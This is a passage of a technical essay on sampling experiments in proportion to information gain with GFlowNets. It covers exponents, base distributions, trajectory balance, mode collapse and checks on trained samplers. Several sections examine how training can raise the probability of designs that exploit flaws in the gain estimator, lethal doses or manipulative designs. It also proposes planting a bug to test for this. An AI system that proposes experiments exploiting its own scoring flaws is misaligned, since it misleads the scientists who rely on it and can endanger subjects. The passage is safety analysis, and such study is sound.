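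Misspecification doesn't always do this much damage. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) compares standard and robust methods on four design problems. The robust method gives less weight to results that may be corrupt, both when choosing experiments and when learning from them. In a sensor problem with two sources, corrupted readings made the standard method miss at least one source, while the robust method found both. When the only error was a slightly wrong noise model, the standard method still worked well. In a drug study with five measurement times, the robust method often did best when the data had many outliers or the noise model was wrong, but it did worse than the standard method when the model was correct.

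Saravanan and colleagues note that most earlier remedies, including one in a 2025 workshop paper by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth, adjust the model or the information gain formula. Other work explains why high information gain isn't enough. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that the usual method picks informative experiments, but the model must later make predictions about cases as they naturally occur. Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that when the model is wrong, the highest-ranked designs can lead to confident but incorrect conclusions.

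### Checking the estimates

A laboratory can detect random overestimates by recomputing the gain of a chosen experiment with fresh samples. In the example with 10,000 experiments, the new estimate for the maximizer's pick would average 1 bit instead of 2.9. With a trained estimator, developers would need to train another network on new simulated data or compare the score with a separate nested Monte Carlo estimate, because running the same network again isn't enough.

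Comparing the predicted gain with the gain after the experiment can fail to show that the model is wrong if both are calculated from the same model. In the example where the model uses B's probabilities for C, either result moves one theory from 50% to 90%. The calculated gain is therefore always 0.531 bits, as predicted. But if theory 1 is true, 40% of the results wrongly favour theory 2. The average logarithm of the probability given to the true theory falls by 0.42 bits, so a single run is misleading on average. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a score that accounts for such losses by comparing the inference with a separate model treated as the truth.

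A laboratory doesn't know the true theory, so it needs another standard. It can check whether the updated theories make better predictions for a separate set of experiments, chosen at random. It can also repeat an experiment. If C comes out positive 60% of the time over many runs, theory 1's prediction of 90% and theory 2's prediction of 10% must both be wrong. A single result is rarely enough for either check, because even a good experiment sometimes gives a misleading result.

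Testing for missing theories requires someone to propose alternatives. One approach, described in *Optimal experimental design* (2024), is to simulate results from one model and calculate each experiment's value with another. If the ranking of experiments changes substantially when the simulated results come from a plausible rival model, the original estimates are fragile. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* accounts for this risk when choosing experiments by looking for designs that perform well even in the worst case. But *Optimal experimental design* calls approaches that rely on a better model "at best a partial solution", because someone has to be able to create that model.

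Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory experiments, and a proportional sampler does some of this by occasionally drawing experiments with low estimated information gain. But it never draws an experiment whose estimate is zero. The estimate is zero when every theory on the list predicts the same result, even though a different result would show that all of them are wrong.

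## Choosing what the probabilities are proportional to

A proportional sampler uses the information gain itself as each experiment's weight in the lottery. Other weights are possible, and many of them fit one formula:

P(x) = b(x) · I(x)^β / Z.

Here b(x) is the probability of experiment x under the base distribution. The *exponent* β is applied to the gain I(x), and Z is the sum of b(x) · I(x)^β over all experiments, which makes the probabilities add up to one. An exponent of 0 gives the base distribution, and an exponent of 1 gives the proportional sampler. As β grows, the rule approaches the maximizer.

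The ratio of two experiments' probabilities is the ratio of their information gains, raised to the power β, times the ratio of their base probabilities. Bengio and colleagues did not specify β or the base probabilities. These choices largely determine how the sampler behaves, including how far it can raise any experiment's probability above its base level.

### Powers and exponentials of the gain

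The table shows how strongly different weights favour the better of two experiments with equal base probabilities.

| Weight | 5 bits over 1 bit | 10 bits over 6 bits | 0.05 bits over 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of gain (β = 0.5) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Gain (β = 1) | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2 to the power of gain | 16 | 16 | 1.03 |
| Gain to the eighth power (β = 8) | 390,625 | 60 | 390,625 |

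If the probabilities are proportional to a power of the information gain, the preference between two experiments depends on the ratio of their gains, whereas with an exponential it depends on the difference. One argument for the exponential is that five bits are enough to single out one of 2⁵ = 32 equally likely theories. But when every gain is small, the exponential gives a good experiment barely more weight than a useless one. It also gives an experiment with zero gain a weight of 1, so such experiments would sometimes be run, whereas a sampler proportional to gain never draws them.

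A developer could end up with an exponential rule by following a convention. *QGFN* (2024), which presents a way to make GFlowNets favour high rewards, defines the reward as the exponential of a negative "energy". If a developer used the information gain as the negative energy, the network would sample in proportion to e raised to the gain, and the probabilities would depend on the unit. The 5-bit experiment would be 55 times as likely as the 1-bit one if the gains were entered in bits, but 16 times as likely if they were converted to nats. Under a power rule the unit makes no difference, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same number.

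Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, compared powers and exponentials of the score used in active learning, where a computer chooses which unlabelled examples, such as photographs, people should label next. When the score is the information gain about the model's parameters, they consider a power the most sensible choice, because the gain is never negative and examples with zero gain should be avoided. Earlier in 2021, *PowerEvaluationBALD* had proposed the same rule as a way to make a batch of examples more varied that takes little computation.

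Kirsch and colleagues sampled because scores go out of date while people label a batch. In a test with handwritten digits, the examples that started in the top 1% tended to rank low after about 50 more labels, because the model had already learned from similar ones. They used β = 1 by default and found that the results didn't depend much on β, though they also reported results with β tuned to 8 on a dataset full of near-duplicates. This supports β = 1 as a practical setting for labelling images, where no choice of example can hurt anyone.

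They also show that the power rule amounts to maximizing a noisy score. The computer takes the logarithm of each gain, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and picks the experiment with the highest total. At β = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the gain by about 3.6. At β = 8, it corresponds to changing the gain by only about 17%. If there are two experiments and one has half the gain of the other, the computer therefore picks the weaker one one time in three at β = 1, and about one time in 257 at β = 8.

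The exponent β also determines how well sampling protects against bad estimates. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally good experiments, 100 of them overestimated by 2 bits, the proportional sampler picked an overestimated experiment 2.9% of the time. That figure passes 50% at a β of about 4.2 and reaches 98.5% at β = 8, which is almost as bad as the maximizer. Sampling in proportion to 2 to the power of the gain gives 3.9%.

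Jain and colleagues suggested information gain per unit of cost as a reward. A developer who adds an exponent to this reward must decide whether to apply it to the whole ratio or only to the gain. Suppose the 5-bit experiment costs ten times as much as the 1-bit one. Without an exponent, it is half as likely to be chosen as the 1-bit experiment. Raising the whole ratio to the eighth power makes it 256 times less likely, while raising only the gain to the eighth power and then dividing by cost makes it about 39,000 times more likely.

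### How often the sampler picks a dangerous dose

Suppose a patient's response to a drug equals an unknown slope times the dose, plus random noise. The slope and the noise both have normal distributions with a variance of 1, and the dose can be anything from 0 to 10. Before the experiment, the variance of the response is dose² + 1, where the first part comes from not knowing the slope. If the slope were known, only the noise variance of 1 would remain. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with half the logarithm of its variance, so the information gain is

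I(dose) = ½ log₂(1 + dose²).

A dose of 1 yields half a bit, a dose of 5 yields 2.35 bits and a dose of 10 yields 3.33 bits. The maximizer always picks 10. The table shows what the other rules do when the base distribution is uniform over doses.

| Rule | Draws above dose 9 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice (β = 0) | 10% | 2.10 |
| Proportional sampler (β = 1) | 15.5% | 2.55 |
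| 2 to the power of gain | 18.5% | 2.59 |
| β = 4 | 27% | 2.90 |
| β = 8 | 40% | 3.05 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 3.33 |

Proportional sampling is still biased towards extreme doses, but less than maximizing is. The bias is mild because the gain flattens out at high doses, so a dose of 10 is only 1.4 times as likely as a dose of 5. If doses above 9 are lethal, the sampler proposes a lethal dose about one and a half times as often as a uniform choice would. It also achieves only a little over a third of the maximizer's advantage over uniform choice in expected gain.

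The preference for high doses grows as results come in, because each measurement narrows the range of plausible slopes and the sampler recalculates every gain. After one measurement at dose 10, the chance that the next draw exceeds 9 rises from 15.5% to 24%. With further measurements it approaches 27%, because once the slope is nearly known, the remaining gain is roughly proportional to the square of the dose. If the probabilities are instead proportional to 2 to the power of the gain, the chance falls towards 10%, because all the gains approach zero and the choice becomes almost uniformly random. In this example, the exponential sampler therefore starts out slightly more dangerous than the proportional one and ends up safer.

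Kirsch and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only the order of the gains, not their size. With its exponent set to 1, the second-best option is half as likely as the best, the third-best a third as likely, and so on. They suggest it for cases where the scores are unreliable but their order can be trusted. It is a poor choice for avoiding extreme experiments. With 1,000 evenly spaced doses up to 10, it picks a dose above 9 in 69% of draws, because it favours the top-ranked doses just as strongly when the gains are almost equal.

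### The base distribution

The dose limit of 10 is part of the base distribution, so a dose of 11 has a base probability of zero and is never sampled, whatever the exponent. If someone extended the range to 100, the proportional sampler would choose a dose above 10 in 96% of draws, and a uniform sampler would do so in 90%. In this case, the choice of range affects the patient's safety far more than the choice between uniform and proportional sampling.

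Even within a fixed range, "uniform" has more than one meaning. Pharmacologists often space doses by equal ratios instead of equal differences. A base that is uniform on that scale, from 0.1 to 10, gives doses between 0.1 and 1 the same total probability as doses between 1 and 10. A proportional sampler with this base picks a dose above 9 in 7.8% of draws, less often than a uniform choice on the ordinary scale. Its expected gain is 2.06 bits, slightly below that of the same uniform choice, so changing the base more than cancels the effect of weighting by information gain.

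The problem is harder when experiments are written in words. A base that is uniform over descriptions counts every rewording of an experiment separately. Suppose a protocol has ten optional phrases that don't affect what the laboratory does, which gives it 1,024 versions. If the experiment is worth 1 bit, then at β = 1 these versions together are about 205 times as likely to be sampled as a 5-bit experiment with only one description. At β = 8, the 5-bit experiment is about 381 times as likely as all 1,024 versions together.

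Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues analysed a similar problem in building molecules, where adding the same parts in many different orders can produce the same molecule. They proved that if a method treats each order as a separate result, it will sample a molecule in proportion to its reward times the number of ways to build it. Large molecules can then become exponentially more likely than small ones. A GFlowNet avoids this by adding the flows that arrive at the same molecule.

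That correction works only if the software can detect that two results are the same. A GFlowNet that writes protocols as text would treat two differently worded descriptions of one drug trial as different objects. Developers could instead have it fill in a form with fields for the dose, the number of subjects and the measurement. But a kind of study with many possible settings would still get more total weight than one with few, unless the developers first gave each kind a probability and then divided it among the versions.

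Another option is to take the base probabilities from a model of the experiments that scientists run, such as a language model trained on published protocols. DiffBED did something similar by restricting its search to realistic images. Common designs would start with a higher probability than strange ones, and rewording a protocol would matter less if the model divided an experiment's probability among its wordings. Designs that ethics committees reject would be rare, but so would designs that nobody has thought of trying, which are part of the reason for asking an AI for ideas. The model would also copy scientists' bad habits. If researchers in some field often coached their subjects, coaching would have a high base probability there.

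A large exponent can override such a base. Suppose only 1% of past trials used a dose above 5, and doses were spread evenly within the ranges above and below 5. The proportional sampler would exceed 5 in 2.2% of draws, but at β = 8 it would exceed 5 in 29%. A carefully chosen base therefore does little good if a developer later raises the exponent to get more informative proposals.

### Sampling as a route to the maximum

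Statisticians sampled experiments in proportion to a score long before GFlowNets existed, but they did it to find the highest-scoring one. *Simulation Based Optimal Design* (Muller, 1998) reviews methods that Muller and others developed in the 1990s. The score was *expected utility*, the average value of an experiment's results to whoever runs it. This value can be information, the number of patients successfully treated, or a combination of several aims.

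Finding the best design means comparing the designs' average utilities, and each average takes many simulations, as in nested Monte Carlo. Muller's method avoids calculating the averages. It treats the design as random, along with the theory and the outcome, and gives each combination of the three a probability proportional to its usual probability times its utility. Summing over theories and outcomes then gives each design a probability proportional to its expected utility.

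A computer can draw from this distribution with a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before:

1. Take a design, draw a theory, simulate an outcome and record the utility.
2. Propose another design, chosen so that the reverse move would be equally likely, and do the same for it.
3. Move to the new design if its utility is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new utility divided by the old one.
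4. Repeat.

Over a long run, the chain visits each design in proportion to its expected utility, even though each step uses only one simulated outcome per design. The design it visits most often is the estimate of the best one.

The utility must never be negative, which rules out the log ratio that would train the Scientist AI estimator, since a misleading result makes that ratio negative. *Inference and Optimal Design for Nearest-Neighbour Interaction Models* (2010) notes the same condition and describes expected utilities based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence between a scientist's beliefs after a result and her beliefs before it is never negative, and its average over all results is the information gain. With that divergence as the utility, Muller's chain would be a proportional sampler.

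Muller found proportional sampling too weak for his purpose. Expected utility is often nearly the same over a wide range of designs, so the best one is drawn only slightly more often than many others. In the dose example, 1,000 draws would include about 155 doses between 9 and 10 and 148 between 8 and 9, a difference that chance could easily reverse. In Muller's own example, an electricity company had to choose between two types of nuclear reactor and could test one type first. The company had only a few possible decisions, but their utilities were so close that identifying the best one required a disproportionately large sample from the chain.

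His remedy was to raise expected utility to a power, J, which plays the same role as β. For each design, the computer simulates J independent theories and outcomes and multiplies their utilities. The average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages, so the chain now visits each design in proportion to its expected utility to the power J. If the computer added the utilities instead, the chain would still visit designs in proportion to expected utility itself. In the dose example, a power of 8 would put about 399 of the 1,000 draws between 9 and 10 and 268 between 8 and 9, which makes the best region clear.

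This approach resembles *simulated annealing*, a search method that starts by moving almost freely among the options and gradually becomes more selective. Muller recommended increasing J until the sampled designs cluster tightly, then taking their average as the answer. He applied the method to a network of 80 rainfall stations, from which planners wanted to keep about 40. Each design was a list of stations to keep, and the utility rewarded accurate rainfall predictions and penalized cost. Expected utility rose steadily as the search went on.

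Later work also sampled designs in order to find the best one. Muller, Sanso and De Iorio (2003), in *Optimal Bayesian Design by Inhomogeneous Markov Chain Simulation*, built a chain whose rules change as it runs, so that its limiting distribution identifies the best design. *Bayesian-optimal design via interacting particle systems* follows Muller in treating expected utility as a probability distribution, but moves many candidate designs at once and uses annealing to gather them near the peaks. *Efficient construction of Bayes optimal designs for stochastic process models* (2018) describes taking the most common sampled design as the best, with J set above 1 to make that design easier to find. According to *Likelihood-free Simulation-based Optimal Design* (2013), even improved search methods may be slow for some shapes of utility.

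The flatness that frustrated Muller is useful to someone worried about optimization pressure, because it keeps the sampler from settling on one extreme design. But his work also shows that changing just one number turns a proportional sampler into a maximizer, and there is a good scientific reason to change it.

### Exponents in GFlowNets

GFlowNet researchers are also tempted to favor high-reward candidates by raising the reward to a power β. *QGFN* reports that β is typically much greater than 1. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues trained their molecule generator with β = 1 and with β = 4. As they expected, the higher exponent produced more molecules with high predicted binding.

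The main reason to use a high exponent β is that mediocre options can far outnumber the best ones. *QGFN* gives the example of a million molecules with a reward of 0.9 and a dozen with a reward of 1. At β = 1, a GFlowNet would draw one of the dozen about once in 75,000 attempts. Raising β to 8 improves this only to about once in 36,000, and a 50% chance would take a β of about 108. A chemist who wants the best molecules therefore has reason to raise β. But if the dozen were experiments that exploit a flaw in the estimator, it would be better to draw them rarely.

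Raising β also makes training less stable and makes the network less likely to explore options with middling rewards, so it may end up producing only a few kinds of object. The best value of β is hard to guess in advance, and changing it normally means training again. One solution is to train a single network that takes β as an input, so that the user can choose its value after training, but this network has to learn a family of distributions instead of one.

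*QGFN* proposes a simpler control. It trains a second network alongside the GFlowNet to predict the average reward that each possible next step leads to. The paper uses two doors to illustrate how the networks differ. The left door leads to 100 more doors, each with a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a single door with a reward of 100. The total reward is the same on both sides, so a GFlowNet picks each door half the time. The second network predicts a reward of 1 on the left and 100 on the right, so a system that followed it alone would always go right.

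A setting p, between 0 and 1, determines how much the second network influences each step. There are three versions:

- In *p-greedy*, the system takes the step with the highest predicted reward with probability p, and otherwise follows the GFlowNet.
- In *p-quantile*, it discards the fraction p of steps with the lowest predictions and lets the GFlowNet choose among the rest.
- In *p-of-max*, it discards every step whose prediction is less than p times the highest one.

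On a task of assembling molecules from fragments, a standard GFlowNet had an average reward of 0.78, while the three versions averaged between 0.95 and 0.97. Their molecules were about as varied as the standard GFlowNet's. The average similarity between pairs was 0.545 for the standard GFlowNet and between 0.509 and 0.551 for the others. Changing p after training had predictable effects, and some values worked better than the one used in training.

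These results are encouraging for drug discovery, but p is an awkward control for a sampler that is supposed to be mild. The final probabilities are no longer proportional to a simple power of the reward, so nobody can read the optimization pressure from β. A small p can have a large effect because it applies at every step. With p-greedy set to 0.1 and nine steps, the system takes at least one step from the second network 61% of the time. The two discarding versions can make some objects impossible to build, which might exclude a safe experiment because its first steps looked unpromising. Since anyone who runs the system can change p, a safety test at one setting doesn't show that other settings are safe.

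*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts greediness during training instead. A GFlowNet learns one set of probabilities for adding parts to an object and another for removing them, and standard training gives the two equal weight. Chen and colleagues replace the equal weights with α and 1 − α. An α above 0.5 makes the network concentrate sooner on steps that lead to high rewards, and an α below 0.5 makes it explore for longer. Their method found up to ten times as many distinct high-reward objects as standard training.

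If α stays at a value other than 0.5, however, the trained network may not sample in proportion to the reward, so Chen and colleagues start with an unequal weighting and gradually return α to 0.5. A developer could use this schedule to find informative experiments faster while keeping β = 1 as the final target, provided that the network reaches that target by the end of training.

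## Training the sampler and checking what it learned

After developers choose a base distribution and an exponent, they still need a way to draw experiments with the intended probabilities. Scientist AI would use a GFlowNet. A perfectly trained GFlowNet provably samples in proportion to its reward, but recent studies show that real ones can miss most of the target distribution.

### Building an experiment in steps

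A GFlowNet starts with an empty protocol and adds one part at a time until it stops. Each unfinished protocol is called a *state*. At each state, the network gives a probability to every possible next step, and the computer uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Only the finished experiment receives a reward. In their tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) compare the process to building a Lego boat, where adding the bricks in many orders can produce the same boat.

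Suppose a protocol can include a blood test, a scan, or both. The blood test alone has an information gain of 1 bit and the scan alone 2 bits. Doing both also yields 2 bits, because the scan already reveals everything the blood test would. The gains add up to 5 bits, so a proportional sampler should choose the blood test 20% of the time, the scan 40% and both 40%.

We can picture five litres of water, one for each bit, entering at the empty protocol. Two litres flow to the state with a blood test and three to the state with a scan. At the blood test, one litre stops and the other flows on to add a scan. At the scan, two litres stop and one flows on to add a blood test. The experiment with both measurements therefore receives two litres, one by each route. These amounts are the *flows*, and the probability of each step, including stopping, is its share of the water entering the state. For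 example, the network should start with the blood test two times in five, and then stop half the time.

The sampler can build the experiment with both measurements in two ways, so a naive method would count it twice, as with the molecules that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues studied. If each route carried the full reward of the experiment it led to, this experiment would receive four litres instead of two, and the total for all the experiments would be seven. The sampler would then choose both measurements 57% of the time and the scan alone 29%, although the two experiments are equally informative.

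### The trajectory balance condition

To prevent double counting, the network uses *backward probabilities* to divide each experiment's reward among the routes that lead to it. These are the probabilities of each previous state when the finished experiment is taken apart one step at a time. In the example, the scan and the blood test are equally likely to be removed last from the two-measurement protocol, so each route gets half the reward.

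Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this idea into a condition that every route must satisfy:

Z · P_F(s₁ | s₀) · … · P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) · P_B(s₀ | s₁) · … · P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ).

Here s₀ is the empty protocol, s₁ to sₙ are the states along the route, and sₙ is the finished experiment x. P_F is the forward probability of each step, P_B is the backward probability of undoing it, and R(x) is the reward. Z is a number that the network learns along with the probabilities. After perfect training, it equals the sum of all the rewards.

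With Z = 5, all four routes in the example satisfy the condition:

| Route | Forward probability | Z times forward probability | Reward times backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, stop | 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Blood test, scan, stop | 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5 | 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| Scan, stop | 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Scan, blood test, stop | 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 | 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

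During training, the computer draws a route, divides the left side of the condition by the right side, and takes the logarithm of the result. The loss for the route is the square of that logarithm. Suppose an untrained network gives each option a probability of one half. With Z = 5, the left side for "scan, stop" is 1.25 and the right side is 2, so the loss is 0.22 using natural logarithms. Training then adjusts the network to bring the two sides closer.

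If the loss is zero on every route, the sampler builds each experiment x with probability exactly proportional to R(x). Summing the condition over all routes to x makes the left side Z times the total probability of building x. The right side becomes R(x) times the sum of the routes' backward probabilities. That sum is one, because taking x apart step by step always ends at the empty protocol. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) proves this step formally. The probability of building x is therefore R(x)/Z.

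The proof works for any backward probabilities. If one way of taking apart the two-measurement protocol had a 75% chance, the forward probabilities at the first step would be different, but the sampler would still choose the three experiments 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. Developers can set the backward probabilities in advance or train them. Whitammer's group found that training them was much faster on a 64 by 64 grid, because the network could learn any of many correct solutions.

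Earlier training methods checked the flow at each state or step, so the effect of a high reward spread back along the route one step at a time. Trajectory balance compares whole routes, so a reward can affect the earliest choices at once. Whitammer and colleagues found that it usually trained faster, but warn that long routes can make the updates noisier.

The condition also requires rewards above zero, since the loss divides by them. If developers added a small constant to every reward to ensure this, the sampler could draw worthless experiments. A million of them, at 0.001 bits each, would have a combined weight of 1,000 bits.

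### Whether the training maximizes anything

The proportional distribution is the solution to a maximization problem, although researchers often contrast GFlowNets with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible.

Let p be any way of assigning probabilities to experiments, and score it by the average logarithm of the reward plus the entropy of p:

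J(p) = Σ p(x) log R(x) − Σ p(x) log p(x) = Σ p(x) log [R(x) / p(x)].

Write p*(x) = R(x)/Z for the proportional distribution. Then R(x) = Z · p*(x), and

J(p) = log Z − Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p*(x)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so only the proportional distribution reaches the maximum, log Z.

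In the example, the maximum is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The proportional sampler reaches it, with 0.80 bits from the average log reward and 1.52 from entropy. Always choosing the scan scores 1 bit, because the log reward is 1 and the entropy is zero. Choosing between the scan and both measurements with equal probability scores 2 bits.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, extended this result from finished experiments to the steps that build them. *Entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning rewards a network for keeping its choices random as well as for scoring well. Researchers had thought it could reproduce a GFlowNet only when each object had a single route, because it double-counted objects with several routes. Tiapkin's group corrected the double-counting by adding a reward at every step equal to the logarithm of the backward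 probability. In the example, the second measurement brings a penalty of one bit, which halves the weight of each two-measurement route. With the log reward at the end and an entropy weight of 1, the best policy is exactly the GFlowNet's.

The connection also holds during training. If the backward probabilities are fixed and the network trains on its own samples, the average trajectory balance update points in the same direction as an update from *policy gradient*, a standard reinforcement learning method. Tiapkin and colleagues also trained GFlowNets with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. On a molecule task, that algorithm matched the target better than trajectory balance did and found more distinct groups of high-reward molecules. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) cites two other groups, led by Mohammadpour and Deleu, that linked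 GFlowNets to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, but notes that the entropy-regularized objective differs from the standard one.

Without the entropy term, training can make the network choose one experiment almost every time, even when another is equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simplified network that adjusts the probability of each outcome directly to increase the average reward. The size of each adjustment depends on how likely the outcome already is, so a small early lead keeps growing. In the example, the scan and the two-measurement protocol are equally good. If the simplified network started by choosing the protocol half the time and the scan a quarter of the time, it would gradually come to choose the protocol almost always.

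### What the equivalence implies

GFlowNet training is therefore still a form of optimization, and it can use the same algorithms as reinforcement learning. But the finished sampler does not simply seek the experiment with the most information gain, because a spread-out distribution gets the best possible training score. More training should bring the network closer to proportional sampling.

The weight of the entropy term determines how far the probabilities spread. Reducing the weight to one eighth, with the step rewards reduced to match, has the same effect as raising the exponent to 8, and removing the term turns the sampler into a maximizer. Using the information gain itself as the final reward, instead of its logarithm, would produce the exponential rule instead of the proportional one.

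The equivalence doesn't show that the network has goals in the world. Every probability distribution maximizes some score (a fair coin maximizes entropy, for example), so solving a maximization problem is little evidence of goals. A GFlowNet's actions add parts to a description, and the computer calculates the reward from that description before anyone carries it out, which is why Bengio, Malkin and Jain call such actions "internal". Trajectory balance can also train on routes from another source, and its updates then differ from those of policy gradient.

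However, the equivalence is a reason to take familiar worries about reinforcement learning seriously. The training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including designs that exploit a flaw in the information gain estimator. The entropy term limits how much probability each design gets, but it does so whether the design exploits a flaw or is a real discovery. The argument about internal actions would also no longer apply if a laboratory used real results as the reward.

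### How trained samplers miss their target

Bengio, Malkin and Jain say that the main danger in training a GFlowNet is underfitting, where the network fails to learn its target, because the computer can score as many new objects as needed. This happens most easily when the network never visits part of the target. Suppose the network in the example always chooses the blood test, then stops, and has learned Z = 1. Both sides of the balance condition equal 1 on the only route it takes, so its measured loss is zero even though it never proposes the other two experiments, which have 80% of the reward.

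*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar failure with a chain of 100 states. At each state, the network could stop or move on. Stopping at either end gave a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else gave 1. An untrained network that stops half the time has about one chance in 10³⁰ of reaching the far end, and it stops at the near end more often as it learns about the high reward there. When the network trained on its own samples, it first reached the far end after about 190,000 routes, and it still hadn't learned the right probabilities after 200,000.

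The same team tested grids with high rewards near the corners. On a 64 by 64 grid, ordinary trajectory balance had an average error of 0.000366 per cell after 10,000 training samples. Adding up this error over the 4,096 cells and halving the total shows that 75% of the probability was in the wrong place, as would happen if the network had found only one of the four corners. The researchers then trained a second GFlowNet to look for routes on which the first had a high loss, and trained the first on routes from both. This reduced the misplaced probability to about 4%.

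In a third test, the networks generated strings of balanced parentheses. The researchers drew 16,000 strings from each trained network and counted the distinct valid ones. For strings of 24 symbols, ordinary training produced 15,309, about twice as many as the version with a second network. At 40 symbols, it produced only 89, compared with 7,746 for the other version, and at 48 symbols the figures were 54 and 7,553. Ordinary training can therefore fail suddenly as the objects get longer, so success on short protocols may be weak evidence of success on long ones.

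The second network helped much less with learning from data which variables cause which, a problem closer to scientific research. With 13 variables, the maps of causes averaged 64.2 errors with ordinary training and 63.0 with Malek and colleagues' method, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Other methods also concentrate on a few outcomes. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows a GFlowNet that should spread its samples over two rings but puts most of them on one, even though some of its training steps are random. Sinha and colleagues tested a common reinforcement learning method and FlowRL, a method based on GFlowNet ideas, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Both methods put most of their probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. The measured distance from the target was 0.028 for both, compared with 0.003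 for Sinha and colleagues' own method, which divides each reward by the outcome's current probability.

The fit can also be poor for objects that the network rarely produces. When the network trains on its own samples, an experiment it proposes once in a million draws affects about one in a million updates. The network could get that experiment's probability wrong by a factor of ten and hardly change the average loss. In a molecule task, Chen and colleagues measured how well the ranking by probability matched the ranking by reward for molecules kept out of training. Trajectory balance had a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match, and its results varied widely between runs. Two other standard methods had correlations of 0.53 and 0.57.

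Researchers usually judge a GFlowNet by how many high-reward objects it finds, but a sampler that accurately draws objects in proportion to reward may find few. On a task of building large sets of items, Chen's group reported a rank correlation of 0.996 for trajectory balance, although it found no sets above the high-reward threshold. This may be correct, since even an exact proportional sampler would miss the best sets if they were rare enough. On a medium-sized version of the task, training with equal forward and backward weights found no high-reward sets. Training with unequal weights found an average of 499, but the average correlation fell from 0.998 to 0.862. A chemist might accept that trade, but someone relying on proportional sampling to limit optimization pressure should not.

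A network that misses part of the target distribution samples the rest too often. For example, if it finds only one of four equally probable regions and samples correctly within it, it proposes each experiment there four times as often as intended. If that region contains the lethal doses, the sampler is more dangerous than its formula implies. If the network instead misses a manipulative design, the sampler is safer than intended, but only until further training finds the design.

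### Checking a trained sampler

The most reliable check is to list every possible experiment and compare the network's probabilities with the correct ones. A common measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and equals the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. In the blood test example, an untrained network that makes every choice at random proposes the three experiments 25%, 25% and 50% of the time instead of 20%, 40% and 40%, so the distance is 15%. Whitammer and colleagues made a similar comparison on grids with 4,096 possible endpoints. A laboratory could do the same for a small family of protocols, such as the 100,000 designs that combine 100 doses, 50 group sizes and 20 kinds of measurement.

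For larger spaces, developers can compare log probability with log reward on a sample of experiments. In a perfect sampler, log P(x) = log R(x) − log Z, so the points lie on a straight line and their correlation is 1. Adding up the probabilities of every route to an experiment may be impossible, so the computer estimates P(x) from a sample of routes. It draws each route by taking the experiment apart using the backward probabilities, divides the route's forward probability by its backward probability, and averages the results over many routes. For the two-measurement experiment, every route gives (1/5)/(1/2), or 2/5, which is the correct probability.

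Developers need to check the slope of the line as well as the correlation, because a sampler with an exponent of 8 also produces a perfectly straight line, but with a slope of 8 instead of 1. Rank correlation is an even weaker check, since it stays at 1 for any rule that puts the experiments in the right order. If the test experiments come from the network's own output, neither kind of correlation can reveal a region that the network never visits.

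Finding such regions takes a deliberate search. Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained a second GFlowNet to propose only high-reward objects that the first one underproduced. In some of their tests, an object counted as underproduced if the first network gave it less than a fifth of the probability it should have. They judged this by comparing Z times the object's probability with its reward. They used the second network's discoveries to train the first, and found more than ten times as many distinct peptides with high predicted antimicrobial activity as earlier methods did.

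The same search could serve as a test. When the second network has an exponent of 1, its learned total estimates how much reward the first network is missing and should fall to zero as the gaps close. But the second network can miss regions as well. *GFlowNet Foundations* notes that training depends on structure that lets a network predict where new high-reward objects are from those it has already found. A design that scores highly because of an isolated bug in the estimator may have no such structure around it.

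Developers could test for this by planting a bug in the estimator that gives one obscure design a high score, then training the network and measuring how often it proposes that design. If it never does, the network could be missing real flaws of the same kind. A more thorough search would find more of these flaws, but training on the designs that reveal them would teach the sampler to propose those designs in proportion to their erroneous scores. It would be safer to keep the designs out of the training data until someone has inspected them and corrected the estimator.

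The checks also go out of date quickly. Each new result changes the information gains and therefore the target, so a network that matched its target last week may need more training this week. Developers have to compare the network's probabilities with the new target even if those probabilities haven't changed.

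## Bounding the harm, and the comparison with quantilizers

Even a perfectly trained sampler will sometimes draw a harmful experiment. But a selection rule can make harm much more likely than the base distribution does only if it raises the probability of some harmful experiment by a large factor. Taylor's quantilizer limits that factor to a value the developer chooses, while under proportional sampling the limit depends on the scores.

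### The quantilizer's guarantee

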